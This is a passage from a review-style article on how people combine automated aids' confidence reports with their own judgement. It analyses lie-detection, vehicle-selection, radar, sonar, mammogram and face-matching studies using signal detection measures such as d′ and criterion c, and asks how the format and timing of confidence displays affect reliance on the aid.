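Part of that last effect follows from the scale. Someone who ignored the AI and always answered +10 would be 15 points away from an accusation at −5 and 55 points away from one at −45, so the growing distance doesn't show that greater confidence made people less willing to accept an accusation. But the scale doesn't explain the whole pattern. For truthful judgements, the average distance did not change significantly as confidence rose, so participants must have moved their answers with the AI's. For accusations, their answers moved less than the AI's did. A clearer test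 would count how often people chose the same side of the midpoint as the AI at each level of confidence.

Rejecting the better AI's advice made participants' judgments worse. Loconte and colleagues measured how well the slider positions separated true accounts from lies, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Participants scored 0.76 with the 89% accurate AI, which scored 0.90 by itself. With the 54% accurate AI, participants scored 0.57, which was not significantly different from the AI's own 0.54.

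The researchers appear to have assigned confidence independently of whether the AI was right, so very confident judgements were no more accurate than indecisive ones. Participants lost no accuracy by ignoring the confidence level, but they were wrong to reject verdicts that were right 89% of the time whatever the confidence level. Everyone saw confidence in the same format, so the experiment does not show whether a percentage or a phrase would have made the accusations more persuasive.

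The skin cancer study found the opposite bias. When the AI disagreed with them, people who had first answered "benign" were more likely to switch than people who had first answered "cancer", perhaps because missing a cancer seemed worse than a false alarm. In lie detection, a false accusation may have seemed worse than a missed lie. In baggage screening, "threat, 95% sure" and "clear, 95% sure" could therefore shift the criterion by different amounts, and an experimenter who averaged the two shifts would miss the difference.

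## Confidence for each case compared with overall reliability or none

Most of the format studies compare one way of showing confidence with another, so they cannot show whether people need the aid's confidence at all. Testing that requires a comparison group that uses the same aid without seeing its confidence in each case. This group may know the aid's overall reliability or have only a general description of the aid and their own experience with it.

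### The vehicle-selection experiment

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* made this comparison with 131 students. In each mission, they chose between two uninhabited vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, giving each its stated weight, and adjusting for conditions such as rain along a vehicle's path. They had 25 seconds to accept the aid's recommendation or pick the other vehicle, and then learned whether they and the aid had been right.

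Each student completed two blocks of 100 missions. For 67 students, the recommendations came with confidence labels. In each block, 50 recommendations were labeled "highly confident", of which 45 were right, and 50 were labeled "somewhat confident", of which 30 were right. The other 64 students saw no labels. The experimenters told everyone that the aid was "only reasonably reliable" but never gave its overall reliability of 75%, so the students without labels had to work it out from feedback.

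The task is not purely perceptual. All the numbers that students needed were on the screen, so mistakes came from arithmetic, oversight or lack of time rather than from difficulty seeing an image. The experimenters scored trials by whether the advice was right, so a correct rejection means turning down a wrong recommendation, and a negative c means a bias towards accepting the aid's recommendations.

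| Missions | Hits | Correct rejections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group without confidence | 88% | 73% | 1.99 | −0.31 |
| Group with confidence, all missions | 89% | 72% | 1.98 | −0.33 |
| Group with confidence, "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% | 1.87 | −0.23 |
| Group with confidence, "highly confident" | 91% | 64% | 1.80 | −0.53 |

Showing confidence had no significant effect on sensitivity (d′) or response bias (c). Based on the published standard deviations, the 95% interval for its effect is about −0.31 to 0.29 for d′ and −0.09 to 0.05 for c. Decision time, workload, trust and ratings of the aid's usability did not differ significantly between the groups either.

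The students did use the labels, though. When the aid was highly confident, they accepted more of its recommendations, both right and wrong. The shift in c from −0.23 to −0.53 was highly significant.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* suggests that the labels had little overall effect because the two levels were equally common and balanced each other out. This explains the similar values of c well, but not the similar values of d′, which should rise across all missions when people accept the better advice more often than the worse. The table shows a trace of this rise, as the group with confidence labels had a d′ of 1.98 over all missions but 1.87 and 1.80 within the two levels. Corrections for small numbers of trials may account for part of that gap. Any remaining benefit was too small to distinguish this group from the one without labels.

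### How much an ideal user could gain

The aid's accuracy and the students' own ability determine how large the benefit could be. The figures below are calculated from the published results, and the experimenters did not report them.

In 20 practice missions without the aid, the two groups chose the right vehicle 84% and 82% of the time. With a neutral criterion, 83% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 1.9. If the student and the aid err independently, the formula for the contingent criterion strategy gives one best c for a student who knows only the overall reliability, and a different best c for each label for a student who sees the labels.

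| What the ideal user knows | Best c | Hits | Correct rejections | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability of 75% | −0.58 | 94% | 65% | 86.4% |
| Aid is "somewhat confident" (60%) | −0.21 | 88% | 77% | 83.4% |
| Aid is "highly confident" (90%) | −1.16 | 98% | 42% | 92.6% |

Averaged over the two labels, the ideal user is right on 88.0% of missions, only 1.6 more per 100 than an ideal user given just the overall reliability figure. Over all missions, d′ rises from 1.90 to 2.08, and c moves only from −0.58 to −0.52.

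The experiment would usually have missed effects of this size. With students as variable as these, a comparison of two separate groups would need about 370 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.18 in d′. The 95% interval for the effect on d′ includes both zero and the full ideal gain. The null result is good evidence against a large benefit, but it leaves open whether students gained nothing or as much as these labels allowed.

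The experiment would have been more sensitive if each student had worked both with and without the confidence labels. The experimenters did this for another feature, how much the aid revealed about its reasoning. Comparing students with themselves removed most of the differences in skill, so the standard error for that comparison was about 0.07 in d′, compared with 0.15 for the confidence comparison. If the labels had been tested this way with equal precision, the same 131 students would have given about a three-in-four chance of detecting the ideal gain. However, people who have learned what the labels mean may treat the aid differently once the labels disappear.

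### What the students did with the labels

The change in criterion (c) between the two labels is more informative than the difference between groups. Students moved c by 0.30, about a third of the ideal amount. Their mean c of −0.23 was almost ideal on "somewhat confident" missions, but on "highly confident" missions it was −0.53, less than half as far towards the advice as the ideal, so they overruled the aid too often when it was at its best.

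The published hit and correct-rejection rates imply that students were right on about 88% of the "highly confident" missions. They would have been right on 90% if they had accepted all of those recommendations, and on nearly 93% with the ideal criterion. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* warns that confidence makes people more likely to accept bad advice when the aid has missed something. That is true of any single wrong recommendation, but an ideal user would have caught even fewer of the highly confident mistakes than the students did (42% compared with 64%) while accepting more of the right advice. The warning matters more where accepting a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

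The students' partial shift should still have helped a little. For someone with a d′ of 1.9, using the students' two average criteria instead of the comparison group's single one would raise d′ by about 0.1 and accuracy by about one percentage point. The published rates imply accuracies of about 84% without confidence and 85% with it. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it matches what we would expect if the students used the labels as their criteria suggest.

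These calculations assume that a label changes only the criterion. The experimenters had hoped that "somewhat confident" would also prompt students to check the recommendation more closely, because some theories of attention hold that people look most carefully where they expect looking to help. Closer checking could improve decisions more than a better criterion could. If it raised d′ from 1.9 to 2.4 on the "somewhat confident" missions, an ideal user would make a further 2.7 correct decisions per 100 missions overall.

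Students took longer to decide and reported a slightly higher workload when the aid was less confident. Their correct decisions took an average of 12.0 seconds on "somewhat confident" missions and 10.3 seconds on "highly confident" ones. But d′ was only 0.07 higher on the "somewhat confident" missions, with a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.20.

Some of the extra time may have come from rejecting wrong advice rather than from more careful checking. About 36% of the correct decisions on "somewhat confident" missions were rejections of wrong advice, compared with 7% on "highly confident" missions. If finding a mistake and rejecting the advice takes longer than accepting correct advice, average times would differ even when students checked every recommendation equally carefully.

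The comparison of d′ between the two labels also has a weakness, because each block contained only five wrong "highly confident" recommendations. The usual correction for perfect scores counted a student who rejected all five as having rejected 90%. The highest possible d′ was therefore about 3.6 on "highly confident" missions and 4.1 on "somewhat confident" ones, so the scores could understate the best students' sensitivity when the aid was highly confident.

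Revealing more of the aid's reasoning had a clearer effect. In the more detailed version, bar graphs showed which conditions the aid had taken into account and how it had adjusted each vehicle's scores, so students could see when it had left out a condition. Mean d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15, and c moved from −0.25 to −0.39. The graphs helped students judge whether a particular recommendation was right, whereas students could use the labels only to decide how much evidence to demand. The graphs did not change how students responded to the labels.

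### Low confidence that means "probably wrong"

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) found a clearer benefit from confidence information. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

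The pilots with updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice than the pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* points to a major difference between the two studies. The icing aid was right 89% of the time when it showed high confidence but only 25% of the time when it showed low confidence. Some pilots reported that they always disagreed with low-confidence advice. If there are two possible answers, that strategy would be right 75% of the time, so the low-confidence advice is as informative as advice that is right 75% of the time. In the vehicle task, always rejecting "somewhat confident" advice would have been right only 40% of the time.

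The value of confidence therefore depends on how much the aid's accuracy differs between confidence levels, and especially on whether the user should answer differently at each level. The next table gives the accuracy of an ideal user with a d′ of 1.9 for three hypothetical aids, each with two equally common confidence levels. The last row uses the icing aid's accuracy at high and low confidence, but the real aid also had an intermediate level, and the pilots' own sensitivity is unknown.

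| Share of advice that is right at each level | Overall reliability | Correct decisions, knowing only the overall figure | Correct decisions, knowing each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 75% | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| 51% and 99% | 75% | 86.4% | 91.0% |
| 25% and 89% | 57% | 83.2% | 89.2% |

With the icing aid's levels, confidence adds about six correct decisions per 100, almost four times as many as in the vehicle task. A benefit that size is much easier to detect, and easier for users to notice.

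The alarm studies fit this account. In the simulated chemical plant, where grading helped, red and yellow alerts differed in accuracy almost as much as the icing aid's high and low confidence levels. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* suggests that the second task in those studies may explain the contrast. The two explanations are compatible, but the difference in accuracy between levels predicts a small effect in the vehicle task without any assumption about workload.

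*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also suggests making the lower confidence level rare. In the vehicle task, that would make the average benefit even smaller. If the aid were "somewhat confident" on only one mission in ten, perfect use of the labels would add about 0.7 correct decisions per 100 missions. But the gain on each of those rare missions would be nearly 6 percentage points, because someone who knew only the high overall reliability would trust the advice far too much. An experimenter would probably need to analyse those missions separately to detect the benefit.

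McGuirl and Sarter's results cannot be converted into d′ or c, because stalls and reversals depend on what a pilot does over time. A pilot can try one response, watch how the aircraft behaves, and then try another. Low confidence from the aid could help by making the pilot quicker to abandon a response that is not working. Tasks with one answer per trial, such as bag screening, don't allow a second attempt, so they may not show a similar benefit even if the aid's confidence is equally informative.

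### Confidence about a target in a radar image

*The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, by Spain and Bliss, makes the comparison with a more perceptual task. Forty-one students looked for an enemy target among ten objects in a simulated radar image shown for one second. A message then gave the aid's confidence that a target was present, as 25%, 50% or 75%, with a coloured bar of matching length. At each confidence level, a target was present on that percentage of trials. On other trials the aid gave no advice, and a target was present half the time.

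Students answered "target" more often as the aid's confidence rose. Spain and Bliss report false-alarm rates and the total number of "target" answers, and the other values in the table can be calculated from these. The calculated values rely on group averages, so they are approximate. The rows cover the clearer of two sets of images, and a negative c means a bias towards answering "target".

| Confidence that a target is present | False alarms | Hits | d′ | c |
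|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26% | 59% | 0.9 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 40% | 64% | 0.6 | −0.06 |
| 75% | 63% | 81% | 0.6 | −0.61 |

Spain and Bliss describe the rise in false alarms as a drawback of showing confidence, and compare it to automation bias, the habit of relying on automated cues instead of thinking. But an ideal user's false alarms would rise even more. For someone with a d′ of 0.7, the best criterion (c) is about +1.6 at 25% confidence and −1.6 at 75%, and the ideal false-alarm rate at 75% confidence is about 89%. The ideal rate is this high because only 6 of the 24 trials at 75% confidence had no target. The students moved their criterion about a quarter as far as an ideal user would.

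The images in the other set were so poor that the students' implied d′ was close to zero. Someone who cannot see the target should always answer "target" when the aid is 75% confident and never when it is 25% confident, and would then be right on 75% of these trials. The students answered "target" on about 80% of trials when the aid was 75% confident and 40% when it was 25% confident, and were right about 64% and 53% of the time, respectively. They responded strongly to the aid's confidence but still gave too much weight to images that gave them almost no information.

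Spain and Bliss also varied the general description of the aid. Some students read that it was a highly advanced system with superior test scores (the "expert" aid), and others that it was obsolete (the "novice" aid). With the poor images, the description changed how students responded to the same stated confidence. At 75%, they answered "target" on about 20 of 24 trials with the expert aid and 18 with the novice aid. At 50%, the figures were about 16 and 13, although a report of 50% gave no reason to favour either answer. The description had no significant effect at 25%. People's overall beliefs about an aid can therefore affect how they interpret its confidence in a particular case, even though an accurate confidence figure should make the general description irrelevant.

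The experiment had no group that received the aid's verdicts without its confidence. The trials without advice show only how students performed alone, with a false-alarm rate of 36% for the clearer images and 57% for the poor ones. These rates are close to those at 50% confidence, as expected, because targets were equally common on both kinds of trial.

### Describing an aid's reliability in advance

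An experimenter can also describe the aid's overall reliability before the task and show no confidence for individual cases. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) did this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, using a similar vehicle task with 193 people. Each person completed 120 missions of up to a minute each, with an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. The instructions described the 65% aid as "only reasonably reliable" and the 90% aid as "highly reliable", without giving figures.

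The experimenters counted the aid as reliable on a mission only if it recommended the right vehicle and all the information it displayed was accurate. They counted a hit only if the participant accepted a right recommendation and correctly reported whether the aid's information was accurate. The hit rate was 93% with the highly reliable aid and 88% with the less reliable one. The difference appeared mainly among participants who saw only the aid's final scores, and it was not significant among those who also saw how the aid had calculated the scores.

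The rate of correct rejections did not differ significantly between the two aids overall. Among people who saw the calculations, it was 65% with the highly reliable aid and 76% with the less reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people checked the more reliable aid less. The evidence is fairly weak because the effect of reliability on correct rejections did not differ significantly between the two displays, and a person using the 90% reliable aid saw at most 12 wrong recommendations.

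Gegoff and colleagues call the acceptance of wrong advice "misuse". But as with the highly confident missions, an ideal user would reject fewer of the better aid's mistakes. The ideal correct-rejection rate is lower with a 90% reliable aid than with a 65% reliable one, by 32 percentage points for someone with a d′ of 1.9 and by 20 points for someone with a d′ of 2.5. A fall of 11 points therefore doesn't by itself indicate excessive trust. If anything, people adjusted too little to the difference between the aids.

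The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of the description, because people who read that their aid was highly reliable also used a more reliable aid, and they could learn this from feedback after each mission. The strict definition of a hit also rules out an ordinary d′ or c, because someone could accept the right vehicle without scoring a hit.

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, separated what people were told from how an automated aid behaved. Seventy adults looked for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. In two blocks of 100 images, the aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. It was right on 83% of images and had a d′ of 2.0 in both blocks, but it was more biased towards reporting a mine in one of them.

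| Setting of the aid | False alarms on 50 images without a mine | Misses on 50 images with a mine | Rectangles that marked a mine | Images without a rectangle that had no mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | 6 | 11 | 87% | 80% |
| More false alarms | 12 | 5 | 79% | 88% |

Before each block, the experimenters told one group which setting the aid was using and what false-alarm rate to expect. The other group used the same aid without this information. Neither group received feedback during these blocks, so the uninformed group could not easily tell when the setting changed.

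Knocton and colleagues scored answers by whether the image contained a mine, and lower values of their bias measure mean that participants answered "mine" more readily. The uninformed group did so when the aid made more false alarms, with mean bias falling from 1.12 to 1.01. In the informed group, the values were 1.12 and 1.09, which did not differ significantly. The change in bias differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.02). Being told about the false-alarm rate had no significant effect on sensitivity, but informed participants trusted the aid more.

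The informed group's steadier bias was close to an ideal user's. When the aid draws more rectangles, each one is weaker evidence of a mine, but the absence of a rectangle is stronger evidence against a mine, and these changes nearly cancel out. For someone with a d′ of 2, ideal use of both settings would move c by only about 0.05 towards "mine". The informed group's c moved by 0.03 and the uninformed group's by 0.11. These shifts are all small, and the experimenters did not report bias separately for images with and without a rectangle, so the results don't show how far people leaned towards the aid's answer.

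The wording of the instructions may also have influenced the result. According to the published script, the experimenters said that the aid would make a false alarm on 24% or 12% of "the trials". Those rates applied only to images without a mine, so false alarms occurred on 12% or 6% of all trials. In the block with more false alarms, a person who took the script literally would have concluded that only 58% of the rectangles marked a mine, rather than the true 79%. The informed group's caution could therefore have come partly from an exaggerated warning. Telling people how often a rectangle marked a mine would have avoided the ambiguity.

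## Confidence shown before, with or after the stimulus

Experimenters can state an aid's overall reliability before a block begins, but they have to show its confidence in a single case during that case. A display reading "80% sure" could appear before a screener sees the X-ray image, while the image is visible, or after it has gone. It may also matter whether the screener has already given an answer. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* distinguishes four timings for AI advice: with the problem, after the person's first answer, when the person asks for it, or after a delay.

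The order of the automation's report and the stimulus makes no difference to an ideal user, who adds the same log odds either way. For real people, the report can affect a decision by shifting their criterion or by changing the evidence they get from the image.

A report shown before the image can change both what the screener sees and the screener's decision criterion. It can direct attention, as when a screener who reads "knife likely" looks for knife shapes, and it can make the screener search more or less carefully. The screener also has to remember the report while examining the image. A report shown after the image has gone can only move the criterion, because it comes too late to change what the screener saw.

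A concurrent report can affect both the criterion and the search, but reading it leaves less time to view the image. Suppose a bag stays on the screen for two seconds and the screener spends half a second reading the report. If each moment of viewing adds equally good, independent evidence, d′ grows with the square root of viewing time, and a d′ of 1.5 would fall to 1.3.

People with no time limit may look for longer when they have automation output. In *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), a pilot study of chest X-rays, radiologists took longer to read images that appeared with a computer's marks. Their eye movements suggested that they found suspicious areas quickly and then spent time verifying them. *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025) timed two readers, whose median reading times rose from 107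 to 122 seconds and from 89 to 103 seconds with AI assistance. Both studies compared reading with and without AI output, so they don't show whether displaying it earlier or later would reduce the extra time.

Signal detection measures only partly separate changes in evidence from changes in criterion. If a report leads people to search better or worse, d′ changes on trials with that report. But a report of "threat" might also make every bag look slightly more threatening. If the evidence increased equally for threat bags and harmless bags, d′ would stay the same and c would change exactly as it would with a shift in criterion.

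### Cues before and after a stream of patches

Bang and Rahnev (2017), in *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, gave people the same information before or after a stimulus. Thirty people watched 30 striped patches, shown one after another in half a second, and judged whether the stripes tilted left or right on average. The tilt varied widely from patch to patch, with a mean typically about 7.5 degrees to one side.

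In some blocks, a symbol appeared before the patches, and in others it appeared after them, always with a half-second gap. On three-quarters of trials, the symbol pointed left or right to indicate the more likely answer, and it was correct two-thirds of the time. On the remaining trials, it gave no information. The experimenters explained all this to participants and gave them feedback after each of the 480 trials.

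Each patch appeared for a single frame in the same place as the one before, which erased any visual trace of the earlier patch. By the time a late symbol appeared, no image remained for it to alter, so it could only affect the criterion. If early symbols also changed what people saw, their effects should have differed from those of late symbols.

| Symbol | c when the symbol came before | c when the symbol came after |
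|---|---|---|
| Left more likely | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| No information | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Right more likely | −0.28 | −0.45 |

Negative values of the criterion, c, favour "right". The difference in c between the two directions was 0.46 when the symbol came first and 0.82 when it came last. The ideal difference was 1.13, so people moved their criterion about 40% of the ideal distance with early symbols and about 70% with late ones. The late symbol's effect was larger by 0.36 (95% interval about 0.2 to 0.5), and it was larger for 25 of the 30 people.

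Timing had no significant effect on d′. Judging by the number of trials, the experiment would usually have missed a difference smaller than about 0.15, even with left and right symbols combined. However, the small differences favored one timing for left symbols and the other for right symbols, so there was no sign that either timing was better overall.

Bang and Rahnev also estimated how strongly each patch influenced people's answers. These weights did not depend significantly on when the symbol appeared. If an early symbol had made people more sensitive to the first few patches that agreed with it, those patches should have counted for more when the symbol came first. The first 28 patches had an average weight of 0.78 and the last two had weights of 1.01 and 1.10, so people relied more on what they had seen most recently.

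Symbols that pointed left or right reduced the average weight of the patches from 1.42 to 1.31. A change in criterion would have this effect, because the answer would then depend partly on the symbol. A simple model that changed only the criterion also reproduced how the influence of different tilts varied with the symbol. Bang and Rahnev conclude that early and late cues both work by changing the criterion.

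People who responded strongly to early symbols also tended to respond strongly to late ones (r = 0.75). This correlation is limited evidence for a shared mechanism, because someone who pays close attention to symbols in general would respond strongly to both, even if the early ones partly changed what that person saw. The patch weights and the lack of any clear change in d′ are better evidence.

The symbols stood for probabilities that the experimenters set, not for an automated aid's confidence, so participants had no aid to trust or distrust. They also had to learn only one informative probability level. People's underuse of such information should carry over to confidence reports, since people also moved their criterion too little in the colour and vehicle tasks. It is less certain that a late report would have more influence, because people might resist an aid that contradicts an impression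 they have already formed.

The conclusion about evidence carries over less well. The patches all appeared in one place for a fixed time, so participants could not search elsewhere or stop early. Bang and Rahnev describe earlier experiments in which knowing what kind of object to expect did improve sensitivity, and they attribute the improvement to attention. A baggage aid that reports only "threat, 80% sure" gives a screener little information about which features to look for, but it could still affect how long the screener searches.

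### Payoffs before and after the stimulus

Memory may explain why late symbols had more influence. A person has to remember an early symbol while viewing the patches, but has only just seen a late one when answering. Garcia, Rafaï and Massoni (2017), in *Information Order Shifts Criterion Placement in Perceptual Decisions*, found a similar effect with information about rewards.

Fifty-eight students judged which of two circles contained more dots. The circles appeared for 0.7 seconds, and a table showed how many points each outcome would bring. In one version, a correct "left" answer earned 17 points, a correct "right" answer earned 5, and either error lost 1. The side worth more points varied between trials. The table came before the dots in half of the blocks and after them in the other half.

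A correct answer on the better-paid side was worth 18 points more than an error, compared with 6 on the other side. An ideal participant would therefore choose the better-paid side unless the dots favoured the other by more than 3 to 1. The unequal payoffs add ln 3, or 1.10, to the log odds for the better-paid side, the same amount as a report of 75% confidence.

Garcia and colleagues measured bias with β, the likelihood ratio at which a person switches answers. A β of 1 is neutral, and the ideal here was 0.33. The students' average β was 0.95 when the payoffs came first and 0.86 when they came last (p = 0.026). These values correspond to a c of about −0.05 and −0.16, compared with an ideal of about −1.1; negative values favour the better-paid side. Showing the payoffs last helped, but students still made only about one-seventh of the ideal shift.

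The students' d′ averaged 0.95 when the payoffs came last and 1.02 when the dots came last. This difference was not quite significant (p = 0.069), but it fits the same explanation, since showing the payoffs last meant the students had to remember the dots while reading the table. If the difference is real, it cancels more than half of the benefit of showing the payoffs last. With the payoffs in the example, the averages imply about 7.5 points per decision when the payoffs came last and 7.4 when they came first. If d′ had stayed at 1.02, showing the payoffs last would have earned the students about 7.6.

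A late confidence report could involve the same trade-off for a screener who has to remember a bag while reading the report. However, the size of the criterion shift probably does not carry over. Many people seem to prefer being right to earning the most points. That preference would limit their response to payoffs but not to confidence, because using the confidence report makes an answer more likely to be correct.

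### Marks shown with a mammogram or after a first search

Neither of these tasks required participants to search. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) studied timing in a search task where red boxes marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The participants were students without medical training, who saw 1,000 images in each condition. One image in ten contained a cancer.

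The marks were not very accurate. Of the 100 images with cancer, 60 had a mark around the cancer, 20 had a mark in the wrong place and 20 had no mark. Marks also appeared on 225 of the 900 healthy images. Only about 20% of marks therefore surrounded a cancer, while 97% of images without a mark were healthy.

In the automatic condition, any mark from the computer appeared with the image. The first experiment compared this with marks on request, where participants gave a first answer and then chose whether to check it against the computer's marks. In the second experiment, participants gave a first answer and then always saw the image again with any mark.

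| When the marks appeared | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *First experiment (19 people analysed)* | | |
| With the image | 26% | 30% |
| On request | 32% | 17% |
| *Second experiment (20 people)* | | |
| With the image | 29% | No significant difference |
| After a first search | 21% | No significant difference |

Participants asked for the marks on only 34% of trials and were not significantly more likely to do so when a cancer was present. Haste may partly explain this. About 14% of responses in the first experiment came within 200 milliseconds, too soon for a proper search, and Kunar removed them from the analysis. She encouraged participants in the second experiment to take their time, and removed only 1.1% of responses.

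Showing the marks after a first search reduced misses, but mainly when a mark was in the wrong place. When the mark was correct, participants missed more cancers if it came later (11%) than if it came with the image (6%). Kunar suggests that a late mark is easier to ignore, which reduces misses when the mark is wrong but increases them when it is correct. People may also dismiss a mark that contradicts the answer they have just given.

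The best timing therefore depends on the aid's accuracy. If the overall miss rates of 21% and 29% give equal weight to correct, misplaced and missing marks, participants would have missed about 17% and 20% of the actual mix of cancers. In that case, showing the marks immediately would lead to fewer misses if the aid correctly marked more than about 75% of cancers and people behaved in the same way. If the published rates already reflect the actual mix, that threshold is about 85%.

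Kunar found no overall effect of timing on d′ in either experiment. In both, she reported that participants were more willing to answer "cancer" when marks came on request or after a first search. But in the first experiment, marks on request led to more misses and fewer false alarms, which suggests the opposite bias. The average rates imply that c rose from about −0.06 to 0.24 (negative values favour "cancer"). Averaging across people who differ widely can distort these figures, but the contradiction makes the reported bias unreliable.

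Kunar calls the results of the second experiment puzzling, because fewer misses with the same number of false alarms should raise d′. False alarms may have risen by too little for the experiment to detect. If they were rare, a rise from 3% to 5% would cancel the effect on d′ of reducing misses from 29% to 21%. In 1,000 images, that would mean 8 more cancers found and 18 more false alarms.

These marks showed a location but no degree of certainty. A red box draws the eye to one part of the image, so delaying it prevents distraction during the first search. A percentage beside the image would not draw attention to the wrong place, so delaying it might help less. Searching first also gave participants a second look at the image, although this look lasted only half a second on average, compared with 1.3 seconds for the first.

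A late report can affect the search before it if people know the report is coming. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues (2019), in which people looked at less of an image on their first search when they expected to see the computer's marks afterwards than when they had no help. This matters because, according to Kunar, the US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to look at the image alone before they see the marks. An experimenter who compares early and late reports therefore also needs a group that expects no report.

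### Advice after one's own answer

Designers who delay AI advice often do so for a different reason, to avoid anchoring. People who see the advice first may start from it and adjust too little. Forming an opinion first might protect them from wrong advice, but it might also make them defend their own mistakes.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this in three online experiments. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right on 92.5% of pairs. The first experiment compared advice shown with the photographs to advice given only on request. The 80 participants requested advice on 27% of pairs, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. For someone who is right on 90% of pairs when advice is always visible, the published interval for the effect of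 giving it only on request runs from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 0.4.

In another experiment, 86 people either saw the advice with the photographs or gave a first answer and saw the advice only if the AI disagreed. The table shows their final answers as shares of all pairs. The last two rows are calculated from these shares and score trials by whether the AI was right.

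| Measure | Advice with the photographs | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Participant wrong, AI right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Participant and AI both wrong | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| d′ | 2.13 | 2.03 |
| c (negative = towards the AI's answer) | −0.49 | −0.70 |

The difference in total errors was not significant. If participants favoured neither "same" nor "different", the difference corresponds to a rise of about 0.13 in d′ when trials are scored by whether the photographs really matched. The final answers of participants who gave a first answer agreed with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so there is no sign that these participants generally resisted late advice.

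Kokje and colleagues emphasise that participants followed less of the wrong advice they saw after disagreeing with the AI. When the two disagreed about a pair, participants switched to the AI's answer about 59% of the time if it was right and 16% if it was wrong. But these figures leave out the pairs on which both had made the same mistake, which account for about two-thirds of the cases in which both were wrong. Participants never saw advice for those pairs or had a chance to reconsider.

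The two conditions differed in more than timing. Participants knew that they would see advice only after a disagreement, so they could infer from the lack of a message that the AI agreed. Any message that appeared contradicted an answer they had just given. Any effect could therefore come from the delay, from committing to a first answer or from showing advice only after disagreements.

People are also less likely to accept late advice when they are more confident in their first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 trials in which 27 people had initially disagreed with an AI on a reasoning task. They adopted the AI's answer in 82% of trials when their confidence was at the lowest of five levels and in 36% when it was at the highest. An ideal user would also give up a weak impression more readily than a strong one, so this pattern need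 not reflect stubbornness. The analysis did not compare late advice with advice given at the start, so it does not show whether answering first made people harder to persuade.

### The timing of a graded report alone

No experiment appears to have varied only when a graded confidence report arrives. The closest is the remaining experiment by Kokje and colleagues, in which the AI's verdict of "match" or "mismatch" was always on screen. A score for the similarity of the two faces appeared either with the verdict or only when participants requested it.

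The 77 people in the analysis performed about equally well in both conditions. However, they requested the score on only 13% of pairs, so the experiment mostly compared seeing a score with not seeing one. On pairs where they requested it, they were less accurate than when it appeared automatically. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people asked for the score when they doubted the AI's verdict and then kept doubting it. The lower accuracy could also come from the delay or from people asking about harder pairs, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

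The similarity score was also an awkward measure of confidence. The AI answered "match" whenever the score exceeded 60%, so 61% indicated a marginal match and 10% a fairly clear mismatch. Participants knew the cutoff, but they had to work out how far each score was from it and what that distance meant. A percentage showing the chance that the AI was right would have been a better test. Kokje and colleagues analysed accuracy and agreement with the AI, but did not report d′ or c for any of the three experiments.

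The experiments on format and on the value of confidence each used only one timing. In the colour task, the report came before the image, and participants moved their criterion about half as far as an ideal user would. In the radar task, it came after the image, and students moved theirs about a quarter as far as an ideal user would. Bang and Rahnev found the reverse, but the colour and radar tasks also differed in difficulty, the aid's accuracy and the report's content, so comparing them provides little evidence about timing.

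A rough calculation suggests that timing could matter in the colour task. Suppose a later report increased the participants' criterion shift from about 0.57 to 1.0 in each direction, the same proportional increase that Bang and Rahnev's late symbols produced. For someone with a d′ of about 2.2 and a 93% reliable aid, accuracy would rise from 93.3% to 95.0%, and d′ scored by the true colour would rise by about 0.3. Perfect use of the aid's raw value would have improved on perfect use of its verdict by the same amount. However, the experimenter would have to remove the image before showing the report, and some of the gain would disappear if people then remembered the image less well.

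## How operators combine the report with their own evidence

In the colour, vehicle and radar tasks, people leaned towards the aid's answers, so they were using its reports. They still made fewer correct decisions than an ideal user would have. Leaning towards the aid helps only if operators accept most of its correct answers and overrule many of its wrong ones, and two operators who lean towards it equally can differ greatly in how well they do this.

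Researchers have mainly compared two accounts of what operators do: a criterion that moves too little, and deference to the aid on some trials.

### The same lean from two strategies

Suppose two screeners each have a d′ of 1.5 and use an aid that is right on 93% of bags, and half of all bags hold threats. The best criterion, c, is −1.72, where negative values favour the aid's verdict. One screener moves c only to −0.59, while the other accepts the aid's verdict on a random 40% of bags and judges the rest alone.

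| Strategy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | c | d′ (scored by whether the advice was right) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal criterion | 99% | 84% | −1.72 | 1.50 | 93.5% |
| Criterion moved too little | 91% | 44% | −0.59 | 1.50 | 88.6% |
| Deference on 40% of bags | 86% | 54% | −0.59 | 1.01 | 83.6% |

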